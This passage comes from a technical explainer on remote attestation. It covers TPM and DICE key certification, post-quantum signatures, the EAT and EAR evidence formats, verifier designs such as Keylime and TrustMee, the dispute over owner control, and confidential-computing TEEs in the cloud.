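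The manufacturer also has to certify the right key. The Trusted Computing Group forbids anyone to issue an endorsement certificate unless they are satisfied that a TPM meeting the group's specification returned the key, or that an evaluated process inserted it. This is easy to check on a production line but much harder if the device generates the key later, such as after launch into space.

Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, combines the two approaches. According to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, Caliptra derives a second identity from the factory's secret and random bits that the owner can program into the chip when it arrives. If the owner certifies that second identity, a thief who extracted the factory's secret in the supply chain still lacks the owner's bits needed to derive it.

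### Retiring weak platforms

When AMD fixes a security flaw and raises the firmware version, a patched chip gets a new VCEK, and verifiers can start to require the new version. Intel also ties its certificates to security levels, and its service can return a machine's certificate for one level or for every level it currently lists for that processor family.

This works only if the flaw did not expose the secret seed from which the chip derives all its versioned keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, reports extracting that seed with a software-only attack. An attacker who has the seed could presumably compute the key for any version, including a patched one.

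Verifiers can also reject individual keys. Intel publishes signed lists of provisioning certificates it has revoked. A list works well when one machine's key has leaked, but someone has to discover the leak first.

TPMs used to be harder to recover after a firmware flaw. The ordinary endorsement key doesn't depend on the TPM's firmware, so patching a flaw that had exposed the key would leave the same key in use. If the manufacturer allows it, the TPM can replace the seed from which its endorsement keys are derived, but this invalidates every certificate for those keys. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users also had no cryptographic way to prove which firmware a TPM was running.

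The group's answer is a "firmware-limited" endorsement key, which uses the same idea as DICE. A small bootloader inside the TPM hashes the TPM's firmware and combines the hash with a secret that only the bootloader can access. The firmware derives its endorsement key from the result. The bootloader can then sign a certificate that contains the new public key and the firmware's hash. Old, vulnerable firmware cannot obtain the new key. The drawback is that every firmware update, even one that only adds a feature, changes the key, so the old certificate stops working.

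### If the manufacturer's service is unreachable

A chip can sign evidence without contacting its manufacturer, and a verifier that already has the certificates can check the signature. A new server or a firmware update requires a certificate that the verifier does not yet have. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a wiki page, describes a single global address for all of AMD's certificates. One user found that the service returned an internal error for every certificate request, even with the correct address. If a cloud company updated its servers during such an outage, the patched machines could fail attestation while the unpatched ones passed.

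Data centres can keep local copies of certificates and revocation lists using a caching service that Intel provides. Whoever runs the cache can't forge Intel's signatures, but could keep serving an old revocation list that omits a recently revoked key.

Revocation lists normally include the date the next one is due, so the verifier can detect when a list is out of date. If its owner has set it to reject everything until a new list arrives, an outage at the manufacturer also stops the hospital's work. But if it keeps using the old list, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked machine in use.

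### Post-quantum keys in 2026

Most attestation uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute the private keys for either from the public keys. An attacker could then recover the private key for any certificate and use it to sign false quotes on any computer.

D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can collect signatures now and attack them once quantum computers can break them. This is less urgent for attestation than it sounds, because a quote forged in 2040 can't be used to answer a nonce that a verifier sent in 2026, although it could discredit an archived record. The main danger is to devices still in service when those computers arrive. However, many endorsement keys are encryption keys, and an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later.

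The latest TPM 2.0 specification supports ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (March 2026). NIST has standardised both algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum attacks. ML-KEM lets someone send a secret that only the key's holder can recover, as credential activation requires, and ML-DSA produces signatures.

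Products are at an earlier stage. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) distinguishes "PQC-ready" TPMs, which meet the group's new PC profile, from "PQC-upgradable" ones, which can be updated to meet it. The group was still preparing its certification programme for these TPMs. It also warned that having a PQC-ready TPM does not make the rest of the machine PQC-ready.

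Size is one practical obstacle. A quote with two certificates contains three signatures and two public keys. These take up about 320 bytes with a common elliptic-curve scheme and, going by D'Onghia and Lioy's figures, 9,884 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA. FN-DSA, another scheme that NIST selected, has signatures of 666 to 1,280 bytes, and D'Onghia and Lioy favour it for attestation because it signs and verifies quickly. However, it needs floating-point hardware that many small devices lack.

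Processor TEEs have no single specification like the TPM's, so Intel and AMD each have to change their own firmware, certificates and verification tools to replace the elliptic-curve and RSA signatures in the chains described above. DICE is in a better position because its secrets come from hashes, which quantum computers threaten much less than those signatures. A later layer could derive an ML-DSA key from the CDI it already receives. But if permanent code generates the device's first key pair with an elliptic curve, no update can change that.

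Replacing old hardware solves the problem for most owners. The Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) says that attestation keys may need to stay secure for decades, and some machines, such as satellites, will be out of reach for their whole working lives and can only be upgraded remotely. If a device checks updates with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an update and take it over, so the group requires the upgrade process itself to be quantum-safe. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for firmware because their security depends only on well-studied hash functions.

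Verifiers also need a reason to trust the new attestation key. A device in service can generate an ML-DSA key and sign it with its old key, but this shows the new key is genuine only while nobody can forge the old key's signature. Once forgery is possible, a verifier cannot distinguish the device's new key from an attacker's.

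## How evidence is written down and judged

A verifier that trusts the attestation key must still read the evidence signed with it, and manufacturers format evidence differently. A hospital that rents servers with Intel and AMD processors and owns bedside devices from a dozen makers needs a verifier that can read all of their formats. The IETF's common formats would reduce this work, but by November 2026 only the evidence format was a finished standard.

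### The Entity Attestation Token

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a signed message made up of claims, which are named pieces of information about a device or its software. The IETF published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, which is the first level of its standards track. A token can use JSON, a text format, or CBOR, a more compact binary format. An infusion pump at the hospital might send these claims, shown in JSON without the signature and with the last value shortened:

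```
{
  "eat_nonce":    "q7Vb2kXw0TzN5mRc",
  "ueid":         "AS7kQ2vXw9LrTz0mB4cHpdE",
  "oemid":        50123,
  "oemboot":      true,
  "dbgstat":      "disabled-since-boot",
  "swname":       "PumpOS",
  "swversion":    ["3.2.0"],
  "measurements": [[258, "pgBmNGNh..."]]
}
```

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | The verifier's nonce, which needs at least 64 bits of randomness |
| `ueid` | A permanent identifier for this one pump, like a serial number |
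| `oemid` | The manufacturer's number in a public registry |
| `oemboot` | The pump started software that its manufacturer authorised, and the hospital cannot replace the firmware or operating system |
| `dbgstat` | Debugging tools, which could read or change memory, have been off since the pump started |
| `swname`, `swversion` | A plain name and version for the software |
| `measurements` | A list of files and their hashes, in a format identified by the number 258 |

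The exact value of the debugging claim matters because "disabled" means only that the debugging tools are off now, and someone could have used them an hour ago. Even "disabled-permanently" allows the manufacturer to turn them back on.

No claim is mandatory, and receivers normally ignore claims they do not understand. Two products can therefore each produce valid tokens that the other's verifier cannot use. To avoid this, an industry can write a profile, which lists the claims and algorithms that a particular kind of token must use. A valid token also doesn't show how well the device protects its key. Lundblade and colleagues expect some devices to use a TPM and others to rely on "simple software defenses".

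The hospital's rented server would not produce a token like this. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs sign binary reports in the companies' own formats. Cloud companies can add further evidence. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, the verifier receives quotes and event logs from a virtual TPM as well as the Intel or AMD evidence. A verifier still needs separate code for each of these combinations.

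### Formats for reference values and results

Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose a common format, CoRIM, for reference values and endorsements in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*. A manifest links a part of a machine, such as the bootloader of one model, to the measurements a verifier should expect. It can also supply facts that do not appear in evidence, such as test and certification data (IETF's *CoRIM*, March 2026 draft). Some of these facts are conditional. If a laboratory certified only version 10 of some firmware, the verifier should add the certification only after the evidence shows that the firmware is version 10.

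CoRIM is still a draft. The July 2026 version had 147 pages, and *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, an April listing of the group's work, includes a plan to split the draft to make it easier to read. Birkholz's *CoRIM* (2026) is a further revision from November. Other drafts already build on CoRIM. IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) puts the reference values and keys for Arm's confidential computing into CoRIM form, and a draft called CoSERV defines how a verifier can request the values it needs from a provider.

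Two more drafts cover attestation results. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a vocabulary for verdicts. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the EAR, a signed Entity Attestation Token that contains those verdicts.

The vocabulary covers eight aspects of a machine: its identity, hardware, configuration, loaded programs, files, protection of memory, protection of stored secrets, and sources of data. The verifier assigns a number to each aspect it judges, and each number falls into one of four tiers.

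| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | -1, 0 and 1 | The verifier malfunctioned, had too little evidence or did not understand part of it |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier found a reason for caution, such as a known vulnerability |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect |

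If several values apply to one aspect, the verifier must choose from the worst tier. A relying party can then write one policy for Intel, AMD and Arm machines without learning any of their formats, but the values do not show how the verifier reached its verdict. Voit and colleagues leave it to each verifier to publish what it checks and do not require it to prove anything, so the same value from two verifiers may come from very different checks.

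Both drafts date from May 2026 and were due to expire in November unless their authors renewed them. Voit and colleagues' 2025 version had already expired in February. The EAR draft's security section still contained only a "TODO", and the working group had marked the draft as waiting for another document.

### A server that passes the signature check and fails the policy

Suppose the hospital's confidential VM runs on a genuine AMD chip with firmware version 8, which has a known flaw that version 9 fixes. The verifier appraises the evidence in this order:

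1. **Signature chain.** The verifier follows the certificates from AMD's root key to the chip's key, checks that AMD has not revoked any of them, and uses the chip's key to check the signature on the evidence. Everything passes. Had the signature been wrong, the verifier would have reported the value 99, for failed cryptographic validation.
2. **Nonce.** The nonce in the evidence matches the one in the challenge.
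3. **Firmware version.** The evidence shows version 8. The verifier's policy lists this version as genuine but vulnerable, so the verifier gives the hardware a value of 32, a warning.
4. **Measurements.** The VM's launch measurement equals the reference value. The verifier gives the loaded programs a 3, which means that only approved programs loaded during start-up. A 2 would also cover programs loaded later, which this measurement doesn't include.
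5. **Policy.** The verifier's policy combines these findings. The overall status can be no better than the worst value, so it is "warning".
6. **Result.** The verifier signs the result and sends it to the hospital's system.

The signature has to come first because anyone could have made up the other values until it passes. The result might look like this, again without its signature:

```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
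  "iat": 1796126400,
  "ear_verifier_id": {
    "developer": "verifier.example",
    "build": "2.1"
  },
  "submods": {
    "rented-server": {
      "ear_status": "warning",
      "eat_nonce": "m4Tz8cQv1LsX6kRw",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "hardware": 32,
        "executables": 3,
        "runtime-opaque": 2
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Here "iat" is the time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970, and "runtime-opaque" is the value for memory protection. The nonce comes from the evidence, so the hospital can check it without reading AMD's format.

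The hospital's system checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy. For diagnoses, the policy requires affirming values for the hardware, the loaded programs and memory protection. The hardware value of 32 does not meet this requirement, so the system withholds the key. For appointment times, the policy also accepts a 32 for hardware, so the system would release that key on the same result. In both cases, the signature on the evidence is valid and shows that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, including the line that lists the outdated firmware.

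Neither policy follows a standard. The working group's charter excludes policy formats, and Lundblade and colleagues set no rules for how a verifier should process a token. Two verifiers with the same evidence and reference values can therefore reach different verdicts.

Relying parties can also go wrong by checking too little of a result. Fossati and colleagues include a sample policy that checks the verifier's signature and tests whether the status is "affirming", and they invite the reader in a comment to add further conditions. Those conditions matter because, in another of their examples, the status for the customer's own software on an Arm machine is "affirming" although the verifier judged only its identity. They explain that the verifier may not have reference values for that software, and that the relying party then has to complete the appraisal. A hospital that checked only the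 status would give its records to a program whose hash nobody had checked, so it should also require the result to include a value for the loaded programs.

### Where reference values come from

The comparison in step 4 was easy because someone had already supplied the right hash. Getting that hash is usually the hardest part of running a verifier. To check a single server, a verifier may need values from the maker of its firmware, the publisher of its operating system and the developer of the analysis program. The CoRIM draft by Birkholz and colleagues names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible providers, but none of them is obliged to publish values just because a common format exists.

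If nobody publishes reference measurements for the software, an administrator can start a machine that seems clean and record its measurements for the verifier to compare against. The verifier can then detect later changes. But if an attacker had already compromised the machine, the verifier will treat the attacker's software as the approved version.

A signed value from the developer is better, but the hospital must then trust that the developer built the program from the source code it claims to have used. Reproducible builds let outsiders check this. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because the compiler inserts the current time or a folder name, or because files are added in a different order. Developers who want reproducible builds remove these differences and publish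 the exact versions of their tools.

An outsider can then rebuild the program, compute its measurement and compare it with the developer's value. For a whole VM, the outsider also needs the launch settings, such as the number of virtual processors, which affects the launch measurement on AMD's confidential VMs. A match links the measurement to the source code, but someone still has to read that code for flaws. A match also doesn't rule out a compromised compiler, which would produce the same bad file for every outsider.

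Few customers will rebuild every release. A transparency log helps them by making it harder for a developer to give one customer a special version. The log is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. Each entry contains a release's hash and the developer's signature, and the verifier accepts a measurement only with proof that it is in the log. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the operator computes and signs

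```
root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )
```

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b). The verifier uses these and c to compute the root, then compares it with the signed root. Even for a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

A developer could still log a malicious release, but everyone could see it. This deters developers only if somebody watches the log. The log's operator could also show different roots to different people, so independent parties need to compare the roots they receive. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues cite Google's Project Oak as a working example. Oak ties a program's measurement to a signed endorsement in a transparency log, but the check is part of Oak's verification library and works only for Oak's software.

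Closed firmware is harder to deal with. The cloud company often supplies the virtual firmware, the first code to run inside the hospital's VM. If the company keeps the source code secret, nobody outside can rebuild the firmware. As with other proprietary software, a match with the company's signed reference value would show only that the VM started the firmware the company released. That firmware runs inside the TEE, where it could read the records the TEE is meant to keep from the company.

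A transparency log would still help somewhat, because the hospital could check that it received a publicly logged version of the firmware and not one the company had secretly prepared for it. The company could also let an independent auditor read the source code, or let customers supply their own firmware. Without either option, the hospital has to trust the company's description of what the firmware does.

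### Veraison, Trustee and TrustMee

Few relying parties will want to write their own verifier. Veraison, a Linux Foundation project at the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Trustee, part of the Confidential Containers project, are open-source verifiers they can run instead. Trustee has one service that appraises evidence and another that supplies reference values. Both verifiers use separate plug-ins or drivers for each kind of machine, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues counted 11 in Trustee.

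These pieces of code are a security risk because they process complicated binary data from machines that may be hostile. Trustee runs them inside the verifier's process, with large libraries written in C and C++, languages in which a mistake can let an attacker take over the program. A flaw in the code for one rarely used chip could therefore let an attacker falsify the verdicts for every other chip. Veraison runs its plug-ins as separate processes, which limits the damage somewhat.

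TrustMee, which Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built as an addition to Trustee, moves the code that checks evidence out of the verifier. The evidence arrives with a small program for checking it, or with an identifier that the verifier uses to fetch one. The program is in WebAssembly, a format that browsers use to run untrusted code. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the verifier's signing key. The program checks the evidence's signature and certificates and returns the claims in the evidence. The verifier compares these claims with reference values and signs an EAR that also contains the program's hash and, if the program is signed, the signer's public key.

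An attacker could send a checking program that approves everything, so the policy has to list the acceptable checking programs by hash or by signer, as it would for any other measured software. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label its claims as Intel evidence and have the verifier judge them under Intel's policy.

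Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote checking programs for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and for two kinds of software evidence that Trustee cannot appraise without changes. One kind is a policy that controls which containers may run in a confidential VM. Trustee gives the relying party only a hash of this policy, so every change to the policy requires a new reference value. The TrustMee program reads the policy and lists the permitted containers and commands, so the relying party can set rules for them directly.

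In reported tests, TrustMee checked Intel evidence slightly faster than Trustee did, mostly because it used a faster library in place of Intel's. When both verifiers used the new library, TrustMee took 3.17 times as long as Trustee for TDX evidence and 2.7 times as long for SGX. It took 3.67 times as long for AMD evidence, although the extra time fell below 3 milliseconds when the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox. These delays probably matter little, since fetching certificates over a network would usually take longer.

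| Verifier | Where the checking code runs | What the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Inside the verifier's process | The verifier's operator and the code for every supported platform |
| Veraison | In separate processes | The operator, the platform's plug-in and the separation between processes |
| TrustMee | In a WebAssembly sandbox | The operator, the author of the accepted checking program and the sandbox |

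TrustMee cannot detect a mistake in a checking program that the policy accepts. The sandbox can also fail. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues list two flaws in the compiler TrustMee uses, one from 2021 and one from 2023, either of which could have let a program escape the sandbox.

With all three verifiers, whoever controls the key that signs results can produce an "affirming" result for a machine that failed, or for one that doesn't exist. An EAR must include the verifier's developer and software version, but the verifier fills in those fields itself. The hospital can avoid depending on an outside operator by running the verifier on its own hardware, though it then has to keep the code and reference values up to date.

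If the hospital uses someone else's verifier, it can ask for results that include the complete evidence, which the EAR format allows. A second verifier can then repeat the appraisal and detect a false verdict. Including the evidence exposes more of the machine's configuration to everyone who receives the result. And if the hospital releases the key before the second verdict arrives, it will learn of any problem only after it has disclosed the records.

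## Use in company fleets, networks and personal devices

A company that owns its servers has an easier task than the hospital, because it chooses the software and can run its own verifier. It still needs to detect when one of several thousand machines starts running other software.

### Checking a server fleet with Keylime

Keylime is an open-source system that checks Linux machines through their TPMs. It began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version. An agent on each server collects quotes and logs, which a verifier appraises. A registrar records the keys of each server's TPM, and administrators add or remove machines with a command-line tool.

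When a company adds a server to a fleet that uses Keylime, the server's agent sends the TPM's endorsement key and attestation key to the registrar, which uses credential activation to confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. The agent also sends an identifier for the server, but according to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the software does not check by default that the TPM is in the machine with that identifier. To verify this, the administrator can check the endorsement key by hand, keep an inventory of keys and machines, or rely on a device certificate from the manufacturer.

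The administrator then gives the verifier a policy that lists files and their acceptable hashes. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a script that builds this list from a running machine, and recommends using one that never connects to the internet.

In Keylime's original design, the verifier connects to each agent at regular intervals and requests a quote, so every server has to accept incoming connections. Red Hat's *Agent driven attestation* (2026) describes a newer "push" model in which the agent contacts the verifier. The verifier replies with a nonce and specifies which registers to quote. The agent then returns a new quote, the boot log and any IMA entries added since the last check. The verifier also schedules the next check. Red Hat's sample configuration uses a 60-second interval.

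An administrator can make a check fail by running a script that isn't in the policy. In Keylime's documented example, the verifier finds 781 acceptable log entries and one unlisted file, marks the server as failed and stops polling it. The server keeps running unless the company connects the result to something else, such as the keys that servers use to communicate. In tests reported in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in under a second, and the other servers dropped their encrypted connections to the offending machine after about three seconds. If checks are a minute apart, though, a malicious program could run for most of that minute before Keylime detects it.

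The TPM is the slowest part of each check. Schear and colleagues reported these averages for the original version:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical TPM creates a quote | 725 milliseconds |
| Virtual TPM creates a quote | 68.5 milliseconds |
| Verifier checks a quote | 4.64 milliseconds |
| Highest checking rate, with simulated servers | About 2,500 quotes per second |
| Checking rate with a 4-millisecond network delay | 937 quotes per second |
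| Checking rate with a 150-millisecond network delay | 141 quotes per second |

Even the slowest rate would be enough to check about 8,400 servers once a minute. Long file logs would presumably lower it.

The verifying software can also have flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* reports that Keylime's push model sent the same value in every challenge instead of a nonce, so an attacker who controlled a server could replay old quotes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709* describes a critical flaw in Keylime's registrar that let anyone with network access to it delete machines from its records.

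### A false alarm after an update

When a company's servers automatically install a security update that replaces a shared library, the next program to load the library can add an unknown hash to the IMA log, causing the verifier to mark the server as failed. According to *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021), the basic problem is that the verifier detects that a file has changed but can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering.

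If servers that fail attestation automatically lose their network keys, the update could shut down the company's systems. Keylime's developers count a false failure as a successful attack if someone can cause it deliberately, because it might trigger "cascading failures throughout the network".

To recover, the administrator compares the new hash with the publisher's package, adds the hash to the policy and restarts the checks. Some failures also require a reboot. For example, an invalid file signature stays in the log until the machine restarts.

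*PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected updates caused false alarms in Keylime. The researchers also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. An administrator who deals with false alarms by excluding whole folders from the policy would make evasion even easier.

Ruffin and colleagues' remedy was to generate policies dynamically. A company can do something similar by having its servers install updates only from its own copy of the software repository. The company hashes each new package and updates the policy before releasing the package to the servers. The 2021 proposal goes further by using a trusted repository that alters packages so that the verifier can check the changes they make.

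File signatures would avoid most of this work, but according to Keylime's documentation, they don't protect against renaming. An attacker could replace a harmless tool with a different signed program under the same name. In their talk *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters (2025) still listed system updates and policy generation among the gaps in practical attestation.

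### Sealing a disk key

Sealed storage uses the same measurements without a remote verifier. When the owner sets up disk encryption, the TPM encrypts the disk key together with a condition on its registers. In simplified form:

```
setup:    policy = H(R4 || R7)
          sealed = TPM-encrypt(disk key, policy)

startup:  release the disk key only if
          H(current R4 || current R7) = policy
```

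The computer stores the sealed key on its ordinary disk. Only that TPM can decrypt it, so moving the disk to another computer doesn't help a thief. Starting the original computer from a USB stick doesn't help either, because a different bootloader changes register 4.

Software that runs later could obtain the key again, since the boot registers still hold the right values. Microsoft's BitLocker prevents this by including register 11 in the condition for releasing the key and extending that register once Windows has the key. BitLocker also gives the owner a 48-digit recovery key in case a legitimate change alters the registers.

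If a thief steals the whole laptop and turns it on, the approved software starts and the TPM releases the key. The thief still has to get past the login screen, but the disk key is now in memory. Requiring a PIN before the TPM releases the key checks the person as well as the software. Most servers have nobody present to enter a PIN, so Schear and colleagues split the key in two. The administrator's tool sends one part directly to the server, and the verifier supplies the other only after the server passes attestation.

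Sealing has a weakness that remote attestation avoids. If someone discovers a flaw in the approved bootloader, a remote verifier can reject that bootloader the same day, but a TPM will keep releasing the key to it until the owner seals the key to a new condition. Even then, an attacker who copied the old sealed key may be able to use it with the old software.

### Routers, switches and firewalls

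A compromised router can report to its administrator that it is running the right software. Fedorkow and colleagues call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem, and their guide, RFC 9683, addresses it with TPM quotes.

Network equipment is simpler to attest than a general-purpose server because its software usually comes from one manufacturer and changes less often, and because nobody needs to hide a router's identity from its owner. The guide therefore requires manufacturers to install an identity key and an attestation key at the factory. The certificates for both must contain the device's serial number, so the verifier can match a quote to a particular router. The software supplier must also provide signed reference values, which removes much of the work that Keylime leaves to the administrator.

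A router can carry its own reference values because the supplier's signature protects them from alteration. Two routers can then attest to each other without contacting a central server, although each also needs a policy for judging the other.

Policies still differ between owners. In an example from Fedorkow and colleagues, one administrator might consider starting a device from a removable drive a security violation, while another might consider it an authorised recovery procedure. They do not cover virtualised systems, which are increasingly common in network equipment.

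### Security keys and phones

Attestation for personal devices usually covers less of the machine. FIDO authenticators, such as USB security keys, let people log in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. When someone registers an authenticator with a website, the authenticator creates a new key pair for that site. If the site requests attestation, the authenticator can sign the new public key and the site's challenge with a key installed at the factory. The site can then look up the authenticator's model in a public database run by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, to check for known flaws.

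Attestation by an authenticator lets an employer accept only models that keep private keys in protected hardware, but it reveals nothing about the software on the computer. To protect privacy, manufacturers normally put the same attestation key in at least 100,000 authenticators, so the key identifies a model but not a person. But a thief who extracts the key from one device can impersonate that model, and revoking the key affects everyone in the batch. Passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices usually come without attestation, since no single piece of hardware holds the private key.

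In Android key attestation, an app asks the phone's TEE or a separate security chip to create a key, and the phone returns a certificate chain that leads to a Google root key. The certificate contains the app's challenge, the key's properties and the phone's patch level. It also shows whether the bootloader is locked and whose operating system the phone started. The app's server has to check the chain, because an altered app could report that any chain was valid.

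The certificate also names the app that requested the key, but this information comes from the operating system, not the TEE, so a server should rely on it only if it accepts the operating system. Attackers have extracted attestation keys from some phones and used them to make modified phones pass attestation. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and newer phones obtain short-lived certificates from Google instead of relying on one permanent factory key.

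### The objection from owners' control

In all the company examples, the machine's owner also decides what it may run. But a phone's owner may disagree with the bank or game company that checks the phone. Schoen (2003) made the best-known case against this kind of attestation in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

Schoen argued that people benefit when others can't tell what software they use. When Microsoft's MSN website briefly refused to serve rival browsers, users got around the block by disguising their browsers as Microsoft's. Programmers also studied Microsoft's file-sharing protocol and built Samba, a free replacement for its file servers. If Microsoft's software could have required attestation from the computers it connected to, the company could have blocked both the disguised browsers and Samba. A website could also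 use attestation to require a browser that displays its advertisements.

Supporters replied that attestation is voluntary, because an owner can turn off the TPM or decline a request. Schoen considered this unrealistic, since people would face great pressure to agree if refusing meant losing services they needed. Schoen's objection seems right for a bank or a government office, but less so for a service with many competitors.

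Schoen proposed a solution called Owner Override. Someone who was physically at the computer and had the owner's credentials could make it sign a false description of its software. Malware could not do this, so a remote party would still detect changes that the owner didn't know about. Companies could keep checking their own laptops, because employees wouldn't have the owner's credentials. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), endorsed the idea, saying it would preserve most of the security benefits.

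Schoen acknowledged that with Owner Override, attestation could no longer prevent cheating in online games or protect data sent to a computer whose owner the sender distrusts. The second loss would matter much more now than in 2003. The hospital's rented server belongs to the cloud company, whose staff have physical access to it. With Owner Override, they could run any program and still sign the measurements the hospital expects. The Trusted Computing Group never adopted the proposal, and confidential computing depends on the owner being unable to falsify measurements in this way.

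### Web Environment Integrity

Google engineers revived the dispute in 2023 with Web Environment Integrity, a browser proposal. A website would request a token from the browser containing a verdict on the device, signed by a third party such as Google's own service on Android. The website could use the verdict to detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games. The engineers argued that the proposal could also reduce tracking, because websites would have less need for the many details they already collect about visitors' devices to detect fraud.

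Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which all make competing browsers, opposed Google's proposal. Critics feared that websites would reject unusual browsers and operating systems, as Schoen had predicted. Google's engineers had considered withholding the token from a small share of visits at random, so that websites couldn't require it without turning away genuine visitors. But this would have made the token less useful against bots, since a bot without one could pass as one of those visitors. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and suggested a narrower version for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

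### Replies from those who rely on other people's devices

A bank may have to refund a customer after malware on the customer's phone steals money. The customer might want a check that detects the malware, but the bank can't rely on the customer's assurance that the phone is clean, because the malware controls what the phone sends. If the owner could override the check, a thief with the phone and its passcode might also be able to do so.

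Game companies appeal to fairness, since one player's freedom to alter a game can spoil it for the others. Many now use anti-cheat software that runs inside the operating system's kernel and can inspect the whole computer. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes TPM attestation as a less intrusive alternative for Linux. The first check takes about 15 seconds and later ones take under 3. Unlike kernel software, this method doesn't inspect memory while the game runs, so it would probably miss a cheat that alters the game in memory.

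These are good reasons to check a device, but a bank can do so without accepting only software that Google or Microsoft has approved. GrapheneOS, for example, is an independent version of Android that focuses on security. Android's key attestation identifies the key that signed the operating system, so a bank can accept GrapheneOS's keys and still reject altered copies. Many banks instead use Google's Play Integrity service, whose standard device verdict requires a version of Android that Google has certified. A fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails that check, even though a certified phone that has missed years of security patches can pass.

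## Confidential computing in the cloud, from processors to GPUs

A company that checks its own servers wants evidence about each whole machine, because it trusts the people who run them. That evidence is not enough for the hospital, because even an approved rented server runs the cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among many virtual machines (VMs). An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every VM it runs. Perfect boot measurements would identify the hypervisor but would not prevent it from reading the hospital's records.

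Confidential computing therefore attests only a TEE inside the server and treats the rest as hostile. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and signs evidence of that memory's contents at launch. The host can still pause the hospital's VM, deny it processor time or delete its disk.

### What each technology isolates

Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program in an enclave. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes SGX's trust boundary as the smallest on the market. However, developers usually must split their programs into protected and unprotected parts, and many cloud customers would rather move existing software unchanged. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) describes a shift from enclaves to whole VMs that began around 2019, with AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond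 Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that its next server processors would be the last to include SGX, though Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s.

| Technology | What it isolates | What it measures | Who signs | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The enclave's initial code and data, and who signed them | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel and the enclave's developer |
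| Intel TDX | A whole VM | The VM's initial memory, plus four registers that later software can extend | Intel's quoting enclave | Intel, including its TDX module, and everything in the VM |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole VM | The VM's initial memory | The security processor in AMD's chip | AMD and everything in the VM |
| Arm CCA | A whole VM, which Arm calls a realm | The realm's initial memory, plus four registers that later software can extend | The platform signs one token and its realm firmware signs another | The chip's maker, its firmware suppliers and everything in the realm |
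| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small VM split off from the customer's own VM | The enclave's image, kernel and application, and details of the parent VM | Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon and the enclave's developer |

With Amazon's technology, unlike the others, the cloud company vouches for itself. A Nitro enclave can protect a key from malware on the customer's main VM and from the customer's own administrators, but the hospital would still have to trust Amazon's hypervisor. Matt Wilson of Amazon argued at a 2026 industry meeting that people should not treat hardware as a trump card, because software ultimately implements all attestation (Confidential Computing Consortium, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026*, 2026). He has a point, since TDX also depends on a software module, whose base specification runs to 221 pages (Intel, 2026). But with TDX, the company that signs the evidence is not the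 one renting out the server.

Isolating a whole VM makes the trusted computing base much larger. In an example from Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (2026), a service that holds a company's most valuable signing key runs alongside logging agents and web routers that never need it. A flaw in any of them might expose the key.

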